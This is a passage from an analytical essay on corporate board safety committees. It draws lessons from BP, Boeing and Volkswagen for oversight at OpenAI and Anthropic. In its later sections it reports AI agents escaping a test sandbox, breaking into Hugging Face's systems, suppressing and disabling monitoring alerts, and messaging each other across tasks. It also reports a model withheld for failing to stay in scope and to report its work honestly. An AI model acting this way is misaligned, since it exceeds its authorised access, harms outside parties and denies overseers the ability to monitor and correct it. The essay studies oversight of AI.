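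The judge relied heavily on what was missing from Boeing's records. The shareholders had obtained board documents before suing, and, as Weil notes, the judge considered it reasonable to infer that information helpful to the directors did not exist if it was absent from those documents. This gives boards a strong incentive to discuss safety and keep minutes. As in the Santos case, good records may help them whether or not anyone acts on those records. A company can defeat the first kind of Caremark claim largely by having a committee that meets and receives reports.

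In April 2019 Boeing's directors set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. In August they established a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, first chaired by the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, to oversee the safety of design, manufacturing and operation. On the temporary committee's advice, Boeing also created a central safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of business units. It appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. A settlement with shareholders added an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns, yearly public reporting on safety and another director with relevant experience.

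By January 2024 Boeing's committee had much of what the CSB had wanted at BP. Its chairman, David Joyce, had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, and its members included John Richardson, an admiral who had overseen the US Navy's nuclear reactors. On 5 January a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing, because factory workers had removed the panel to make a repair and had not put the bolts back.

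The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, similar to what the Baker Panel had found at BP 17 years earlier. Boeing had no record of the door plug's removal, so the lapse could not have appeared in any report to the directors. A committee could still have noticed how often factory records were missing if someone had kept count.

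The committee's minutes are private and the visible changes after the accident came from elsewhere, so its own response is hard to determine. The board announced in March 2024 that the chief executive, David Calhoun, would leave by the end of the year. Boeing made safety and quality the basis for 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business. In May, managers gave the FAA an improvement plan with indicators such as the hours workers spend redoing faulty work. The Baker Panel had recommended leading indicators of this kind, and the committee could have asked for them in 2019.

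The committee may still have helped. Nobody can know what accidents would have happened without it, and four years is a short time to change a company of that size. Boeing's case is better evidence that an expert committee is not enough than that it is useless.

### Four possible checks compared

| | BP, April 2010 | Volkswagen, September 2015 | Boeing, October 2018 | Boeing, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
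| Independence | All committee members non-executive | Almost none on the stricter tests | All directors except the chief executive | All directors except the chief executive |
| Committee | Safety, ethics and environment; seven meetings a year | None for the environment | None for safety | Aerospace safety, with expert members |
| Information | Extensive, but centred on refineries and injuries | Disputed | No regular safety reports | Regular reports, but gaps in factory records |
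| Power to stop work | Could recommend to the board | Could dismiss the managers | Full board only | Full board only |

Boards failed both with and without independent directors. BP's and Boeing's directors met the formal tests of independence and still missed the danger, while most of Volkswagen's did not meet them. The label can also mean little, since Calhoun had been an independent director at Boeing for about ten years before he became chief executive in 2020. Like the conflicting statistical results, these cases give no reason to expect independence to have a large effect in either direction.

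Poor information fits the pattern better. Before the crashes, Boeing's directors had no system for receiving safety information, while BP's directors received a great deal of information about the wrong hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* recommends monthly safety briefings, immediate news of incidents, site visits and at least one director with the training to interpret the data. The federal offshore regulator had declined to issue such guidance, saying it lacked the authority. BP's committee already followed some of these practices, so the quality of directors' questions probably matters as much as the number of briefings.

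Boards also need a way to receive warnings that does not depend on the managers those warnings embarrass. Before a 2010 explosion killed 29 men at Pike River, a New Zealand coal mine, an insurer's survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that the mine's board never learned of the result. Pike River's safety committee had not met for 13 months, though its charter required it to meet at least every six months.

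The boards mostly did not use their power to stop work, and regulators intervened instead. The EPA and its Californian counterpart refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the cars' emissions, which led to its confession. China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and after the door panel accident the FAA limited production until Boeing could show that its factories had improved. Boeing's board agreed to suspend MAX production in December 2019, but by then the company had about 400 aircraft it could not deliver.

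A committee that meets every few weeks could not have intervened on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew made the fatal decisions within hours, but a board can set conditions in advance. BP had written a stricter safety management system after Texas City, and the CSB found that the system's introduction lagged behind the planning and drilling of the Macondo well. BP's directors were following the system's progress and could have barred crews from drilling any high-risk well until the system was working there and an outsider had confirmed it.

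## Board safety committees at frontier AI developers

Directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to judge safety claims made by managers who know far more than they do, much as BP's and Boeing's directors did. Some of these companies now have a board safety committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee the safety of the company's models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had one since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has one but relies mainly on an outside trust that chooses most of its directors.

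Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns. Directors of an ordinary company such as Boeing have no equivalent duty. The directors of a public benefit corporation still decide how much weight the mission gets, so it matters who they are and who can remove them.

### How OpenAI's committee became independent

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Altman was reinstated within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The directors had the legal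 power to remove Altman but could not prevent his return.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee the following year. In August 2024, according to OpenAI (2024), it consisted of six directors, including Altman and the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, along with technical experts from the company. Like the committee at Santos, it made recommendations, so Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of projects he ran.

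The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended, among other things, making safety oversight independent. OpenAI adopted this in September, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman, Taylor and the staff experts left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

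Under the new arrangement, managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models, including the results of monitoring after release, and approves the framework that sets the criteria for a launch. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release that the rest of the board wanted.

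### What California and Delaware required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and holds 26% of its equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change for about a year before allowing it. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes Kolter's oversight as a key part of the agreements under which they did so.

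Under those agreements, safety and security decisions must take priority over financial considerations. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and that the committee belongs to the Foundation. The memorandum with California also explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

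Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee can overrule that decision even if the model has passed every test in the framework. Few of the sustainability committees in the earlier studies are likely to have had a similar power.

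A committee with approval power would have to sign off on each model before release, whereas OpenAI can apparently release a model unless its safety committee vetoes it. The committee's members therefore need to learn about a problem early enough to object, and they learn about problems mainly from briefings by the managers who want to release the model.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He also described that authority as the ability to "request delays", which sounds weaker than halting a release, though he may not have chosen the phrase precisely. The agreements probably matter most because they make the committee's authority harder to undo. OpenAI could have rewritten its 2024 arrangement at any time, but doing so now would break a commitment to two attorneys general.

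The committee's veto covers model releases, but a model can do harm before release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that in 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during testing. The committee's broader power to require changes to safety procedures could presumably extend to testing.

### Who sits on both of OpenAI's boards

The Foundation and the company each have a board, and Taylor chairs both. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. O'Brien reports that the other three members of the committee also sit on "the OpenAI board", which in context means the company's board.

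In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI systems act in line with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. If the three earlier members besides Kolter are still serving, the committee now has five members. Three of them sit on both boards, and two sit only on the Foundation's.

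Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that when so many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The overlap also has advantages, because a director on the company's board can vote on spending and strategy long before a model is ready for release, while Kolter and Christiano can only watch and speak. Even they have some reason to want the company to do well, because the charity they help govern owns about a quarter of it and presumably has more to give away when the company prospers.

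Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, too long ago to count against him under the American test of independence but close to the limit under the British one. He is keeping his government post, but the Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will lose him as an evaluator.

Christiano is unusually frank for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, adding that these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that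 outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Greenwashing researchers make a similar choice when they measure emissions instead of relying on ratings.

OpenAI's committee has two specialists in the risk it oversees, Kolter and Christiano, whereas BP's committee had no independent member who had worked in offshore drilling.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its mission of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees hold Class T stock that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. The stock has no economic value, and Anthropic (2026) states that the trustees own no equity in the company.

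The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. The usual tests of independence look at a person's earlier jobs, so they do not cover an overseer who later joins management.

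Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering describes the trustees as experts in fields that include AI safety, but none of the four has made a career in that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may not matter much if the trustees choose directors who know the subject or who listen to people who do.

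Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

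### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, uses the company's certificate of incorporation and public announcements to work out who had elected each director by early October:

| Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president |
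| Preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him, and its appointees were three of the six sitting directors, no longer a majority.

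Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split evenly over delaying a model, with the trust's three directors on one side, he would have cast the deciding vote. Anthropic changed its share structure when it went public in November and may have changed this rule too. Either way, the trustees could remove the problem by filling the seat.

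Since the IPO, Anthropic's seven founders have controlled the vote for the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they own Founder LLC, which holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share's votes. Public investors have the other 49.9%, so they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes even if they all voted together.

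The trust can remove the directors it elects. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Before the flotation, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, giving the trustees time to act through their directors. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks.

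Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The LessWrong post identified no way for shareholders to do this in the earlier certificate and suggested that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest when the founders and staff are united against it. OpenAI's directors lost in a similar situation in 2023, although the employees there had no formal vote.

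### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the prospectus. The trust fills both their seats, so neither depends on the founders for his place. Neither has made his career in AI. Liddell is a former White House official. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to products waiting until regulators accept the safety evidence.

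It is unclear whether this committee can delay a release. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier told him that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If the committee lacks the power that OpenAI's committee has to delay a release, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to persuade the other directors. The committee has two members, half the median size in Meqbel and colleagues' sample of sustainability committees.

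Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who is its president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust is meant to check the managers, but its control of the board has allowed one of them to help oversee board nominations.

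Anthropic's directors also have the ordinary duties of Delaware corporate directors, including the duty of oversight at issue in the Boeing case. A judge could well regard model safety as "mission critical" to an AI developer, and the committee should help the directors show that they monitor it.

Directors who want to delay a model have some protection. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. An investor who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to object to a pause.

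### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the wording of its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company should:

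1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
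4. designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The Accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, and promised to meet to work out common standards. For now, Business Standard notes, there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

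The fourth layer could let people other than the chief executive report regularly to directors on the risks, whereas at BP the chief executive led management's reporting to the committee. How well the fourth layer works will depend on the third, because an auditor that the company chooses, and presumably pays, may be reluctant to give the committee bad news.

The wording does not specify which test of independence applies. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the signatories did not say that the committee can stop a release or a training run in the meantime. They also did not promise to publish anything the committee receives.

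OpenAI's existing committee does not quite match the Accord's wording, because it belongs to the Foundation's board, not the board of the company that releases the models. The two members who do not sit on the company's board have the strongest claim to independence. A regulator who copied the Accord's wording into law would need to allow for this.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

By signing the Accord, Google, Meta and xAI have each promised to have an independent board committee oversee the safety of their models. The Accord does not name any company's committee or set a deadline for designating one. A board could comply by setting up a new committee or by adding AI safety to the work of an existing one, such as the audit committee. Boeing's experience before the 737 MAX crashes is a reason not to leave the job to the audit committee.

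Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Microsoft has therefore not promised a committee under it, although its board may well oversee AI safety under its own rules.

### The companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI, as promised in the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board body | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | Safety and risk committee; a trust elects most directors | An independent board committee |
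| Members | Probably five, three of them on both boards | Two, both in seats filled by the trust | Not named |
| Information | Managers' briefings and monitoring reports; two members observe company board meetings | Unclear for the committee; advance notice of some steps for the trust | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors |
| Power over releases | Can halt them | Unclear | None stated |
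| Basis | Agreements with California and Delaware | Certificate of incorporation and trust agreement | Voluntary commitment |
| Publication | Proceedings confidential | Proceedings not public; trust agreement unpublished in early October | No promise to publish |

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Accord, so the promises in the last column apply to them as well.

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power, but outsiders cannot tell how it uses that power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help managers speak more openly to directors, and some details could help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee had delayed without revealing those details or what managers said. As things stand, outsiders cannot distinguish a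 committee that has examined every model and found nothing wrong from one that has never objected to anything.

Anthropic's stock market listing will require it to keep publishing information about its governance. Investors may learn more from these disclosures than they have from either company's voluntary announcements, though mainly about who sits on the board and how they were chosen.

The members also have limited time. Kolter was running a university department when he became chair, Christiano has a government post, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. They cannot repeat a model's safety tests themselves, so they need staff who can, ideally staff who answer to the committee rather than to the chief executive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about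 Kolter's committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role."

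## What the environmental evidence predicts for AI safety committees

Too few companies train frontier AI models for researchers to study their safety committees with the statistical methods they use on sustainability committees. Research on ordinary boards still supports five predictions about AI safety committees, some much more strongly than others, and the events of 2026 provide a first check on them.

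| Prediction | Support | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards set up or strengthen committees after criticism or accidents | Fairly strong | Boeing created its safety committee after two crashes; committees are most common in polluting industries | Companies with good reputations also set them up |
| Committees improve reporting more reliably than outcomes | Moderate | Companies with a committee publish better emissions data, but their emissions range from lower to higher | Chu and colleagues found emissions about 8% lower after three years |
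| Independent directors add little without inside information | Moderate | BP's and Boeing's independent directors missed the danger | Nobody has tested the effect of information directly |
| Committees help least where the hazard is greatest and governance is weakest | Weak | Gull and colleagues' results for natural resources and for poorly rated companies | Chu and colleagues found larger emissions cuts in polluting industries |
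| Outsiders cannot tell whether a committee works unless they can measure an outcome themselves | Strong | Changing the rating changed which companies seemed to greenwash | Courts and investigators sometimes reveal what a committee did |

Safety-washing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, is presenting a developer as safer than its practice warrants. If the environmental prediction about reporting carries over to AI, a safety committee would lead a developer to publish fuller accounts of incidents and longer documents about each model, without a matching improvement in how the models behave.

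### The pause in training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A company that only wanted to appear careful could have chosen cheaper measures.

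Neither announcement mentions the Safety and Security Committee, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI was reviewing the attack "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee therefore had a role in the inquiry, but it is not publicly known whether it asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The inference the Boeing judge drew from gaps in the board's documents would be much weaker here, because a company has less reason to mention a committee in a blog post than in its minutes.

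The weeks before the attack matter more for judging the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two nonprofits that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, describes what happened. In May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June, the people handling the problem linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI patched a server that the agents had crashed on 4 July and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

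Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this. If it heard and let the tests continue, its members misjudged the risk despite their expertise. If it never heard, the failure resembles the one at Pike River, where the mine's board never learned what the insurer's survey found.

### The shelved model and the dropped pledge

In late September OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a release is the committee's best-documented power, yet Jain's explanation did not mention the committee either.

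The committee may still have mattered. Managers who expect directors to block a model have a reason to withdraw it first, and then there is no veto on record. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since it had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of two federal agencies.

There is better evidence that the committee has used its power on other occasions. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", that requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee has therefore objected at times, but his testimony doesn't show how serious its concerns were or how many models it let through without a delay.

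The committee's record on OpenAI's own rules looks worse. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the company's safety framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year and an update before any model reaches the "Critical" capability level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI declared Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September without having updated the framework since April 2025. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards for Astra by then and had promised to revise the framework. Even so, a committee that checked the framework's date could have insisted on the update months earlier.

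In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the previous version, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the directors presumably agreed to this one. It is unclear whether any director or trustee objected, or whether the board's safety and risk committee considered the change.

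Dropping the pledge also made safety-washing less likely, because Anthropic can no longer break it. This would improve Anthropic's gap score, as claiming less does for any company. But the pledge was worth having for the public only if Anthropic would have kept it.

### The predictions after 2026

OpenAI's committee did appear after criticism. The company announced it in May 2024, within weeks of two senior safety figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Christiano joined the committee two months after the Hugging Face attack, and the White House Accord, which promised board committees, followed the same summer's incidents. But OpenAI was also obliged to California and Delaware to have, by late October, a second director who sat only on the Foundation's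 board, so it might have appointed someone like Christiano anyway. Anthropic's trust doesn't fit the prediction, since the company designed it early, without an obvious scandal.

Reporting clearly improved after the attack. OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. It is much harder to tell whether the models became safer. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A high count may mean that the models behave badly, or only that the company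 now looks harder, as with reported emissions.

OpenAI's tests suggest that its models' behaviour has improved. In a simulation based on the evaluation that led to the attack, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and a few weeks later it withheld Astra's successor, partly because that model had failed to stay within its authorised scope. So far, the prediction that reporting improves more reliably than outcomes has held up, although nobody can say how much the committee contributed to either.

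The year's events also fit the prediction about information, the committee's weakest point. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help the committee oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit employed people on AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was talking about research rather than oversight, but he would probably have mentioned the committee's own analysts if he expected it to have any.

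OpenAI had also said that the committee would regularly meet representatives of its safety and security teams. How useful those meetings are depends on how willing staff are to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack and one of whom had helped lead its programme for making the safety case for new models. Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Theirs is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had reported in the summer that OpenAI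 had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which the company denies. If either the researchers or the *Financial Times* are right, the committee may now hear less from the people who know most about safety at the company.

The directors' independence is also open to question. OpenAI easily passes a narrow test of independence, since Altman is the only manager on the boards. But before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, sits on the committee. His company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major customer of OpenAI.

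The events of 2026 cannot be used to test whether committees help least where hazards are greatest and governance is weakest. OpenAI appears to have the most powerful committee and, according to Not For Private Gain, had the most serious incident. But models at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Comparing the companies directly would make strong committees look harmful, much as heavy emitters made sustainability committees look harmful in the 35-country study.

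The attack began during testing, before any release, which is more informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The committee's known interventions all concern release. The committee also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the committee could have stopped the July evaluation.

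Regulators acted publicly where the committee did not, as they had at Volkswagen and Boeing. On 16 November California sued OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This amounts to an allegation of safety-washing, which California has yet to prove. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The attorney general's office also negotiated the agreement that protects the committee's powers, so it now has to argue that oversight failed at a company whose oversight it helped design.

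### Where the comparison with sustainability committees breaks down

Some differences make AI committees harder to study. Suppose there are six developers, three with a committee and three without, and in one year each developer without a committee has a serious incident while the others have none. If committees made no difference, the probability that the three incidents would fall in exactly this way is:

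1 ÷ (number of ways to choose 3 companies out of 6) = 1 ÷ 20 = 5%

Even this perfect result would barely reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The real results would be much messier.

AI safety also has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whatever its source. A count of incidents gives equal weight to an agent that reads a public website without permission and one that steals passwords. Developers find most incidents themselves and decide what to call an incident.

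Dyck and colleagues found no gain from majority voting at family-controlled companies. Founders hold comparable voting power at Anthropic and Meta, so other shareholders at either company could do little about a weak committee.

Other differences favour the AI committees. Many sustainability committees may lack the specialist members that OpenAI's has, though Boeing's expert committee shows that expertise does not guarantee good oversight. The power to stop a release matters more. The environmental studies describe committees that mostly advise, so they may underestimate what a committee with a veto can do, and Kolter's two formal delays suggest the veto is real. A release is also a single, visible decision that directors can delay at a known cost, whereas pollution comes from thousands of small decisions that no committee could review in full.

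An AI incident can move too fast for a safety committee to intervene. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and a committee of part-time directors could not have met in time to help. But the committee could have set conditions for dangerous tests in advance, as BP's directors could have done for drilling.

### Proposals for AI boards

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has published some of the most detailed proposals. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), which he wrote with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, identifies five choices a company must make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. An ethics board need not be a committee of directors, but a company setting up such a committee faces much the same choices.

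The environmental evidence helps with only some of the choices in designing an AI safety committee. It gives little reason to focus on the share of independent members, and it is contradictory on committee size and members' length of service. Researchers have hardly studied binding powers or resources, so the case for resources rests on failures such as BP's.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued for a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works and reports to the board without going through senior managers. Such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

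Of the published proposals, this one best fits the evidence from BP, Boeing and Pike River, where directors lacked the right information. It would also give people in the position of the three dismissed researchers a way to reach the committee without going through their managers. But it can fail if its scope is too narrow, as at BP, where the independent monitor covered only the American refineries. An audit team at an AI developer would need to cover testing and internal use, because a team that examined only finished models would have missed the July attack.

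In November OpenAI took a step towards the outside assessment that the Accord calls for, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

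Altman had promised assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of assessors. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

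These terms are better than those for most sustainability reports, because readers will at least learn that something is missing. It is unclear whether the assessors will also brief the board committee. If they report only to managers and the public, the directors will have to rely on the published version.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to provide its committee with staff and money, and to disclose the size of those resources, when the committee has required changes or delayed a model, and how managers told it about safety incidents. These disclosures would let outsiders see whether the committee was well informed, though they wouldn't make it better informed.

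Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, goes further and asks Congress for legally enforceable standards, because developers now largely decide for themselves how to evaluate models and disclose incidents. The 34-country study of board reforms gives this some support, since the gains seemed to come from countries with binding rules. But those rules changed boards in general, and the committees required in India and South Africa had no clear effect on emissions. A law requiring every developer to have a committee would probably achieve little if it gave the committee no staff or outside audit.

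The evidence therefore supports giving the committee an independent flow of information more strongly than it supports any particular way of choosing members. Outside measurement comes next, because it would show whether the other measures work. A veto is worth keeping, particularly if it covers testing, but so far the case for it is based on reasoning and two known uses.

### What data would test the predictions

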